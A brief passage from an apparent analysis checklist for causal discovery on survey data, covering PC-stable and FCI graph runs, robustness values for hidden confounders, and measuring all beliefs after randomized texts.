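6. *Graphs.* Run PC-stable with the conservative rule for colliders, and FCI, at two fixed significance levels. Report any arrow that appears in only some of the outputs as unsettled.
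7. *Hidden causes.* Give the robustness value for every link that the researchers want to interpret as an influence, and name the measured variables they will compare it with.
8. *Random texts.* If the survey includes one, measure all four beliefs afterwards and report every change, including changes in beliefs that the text was not meant to affect.
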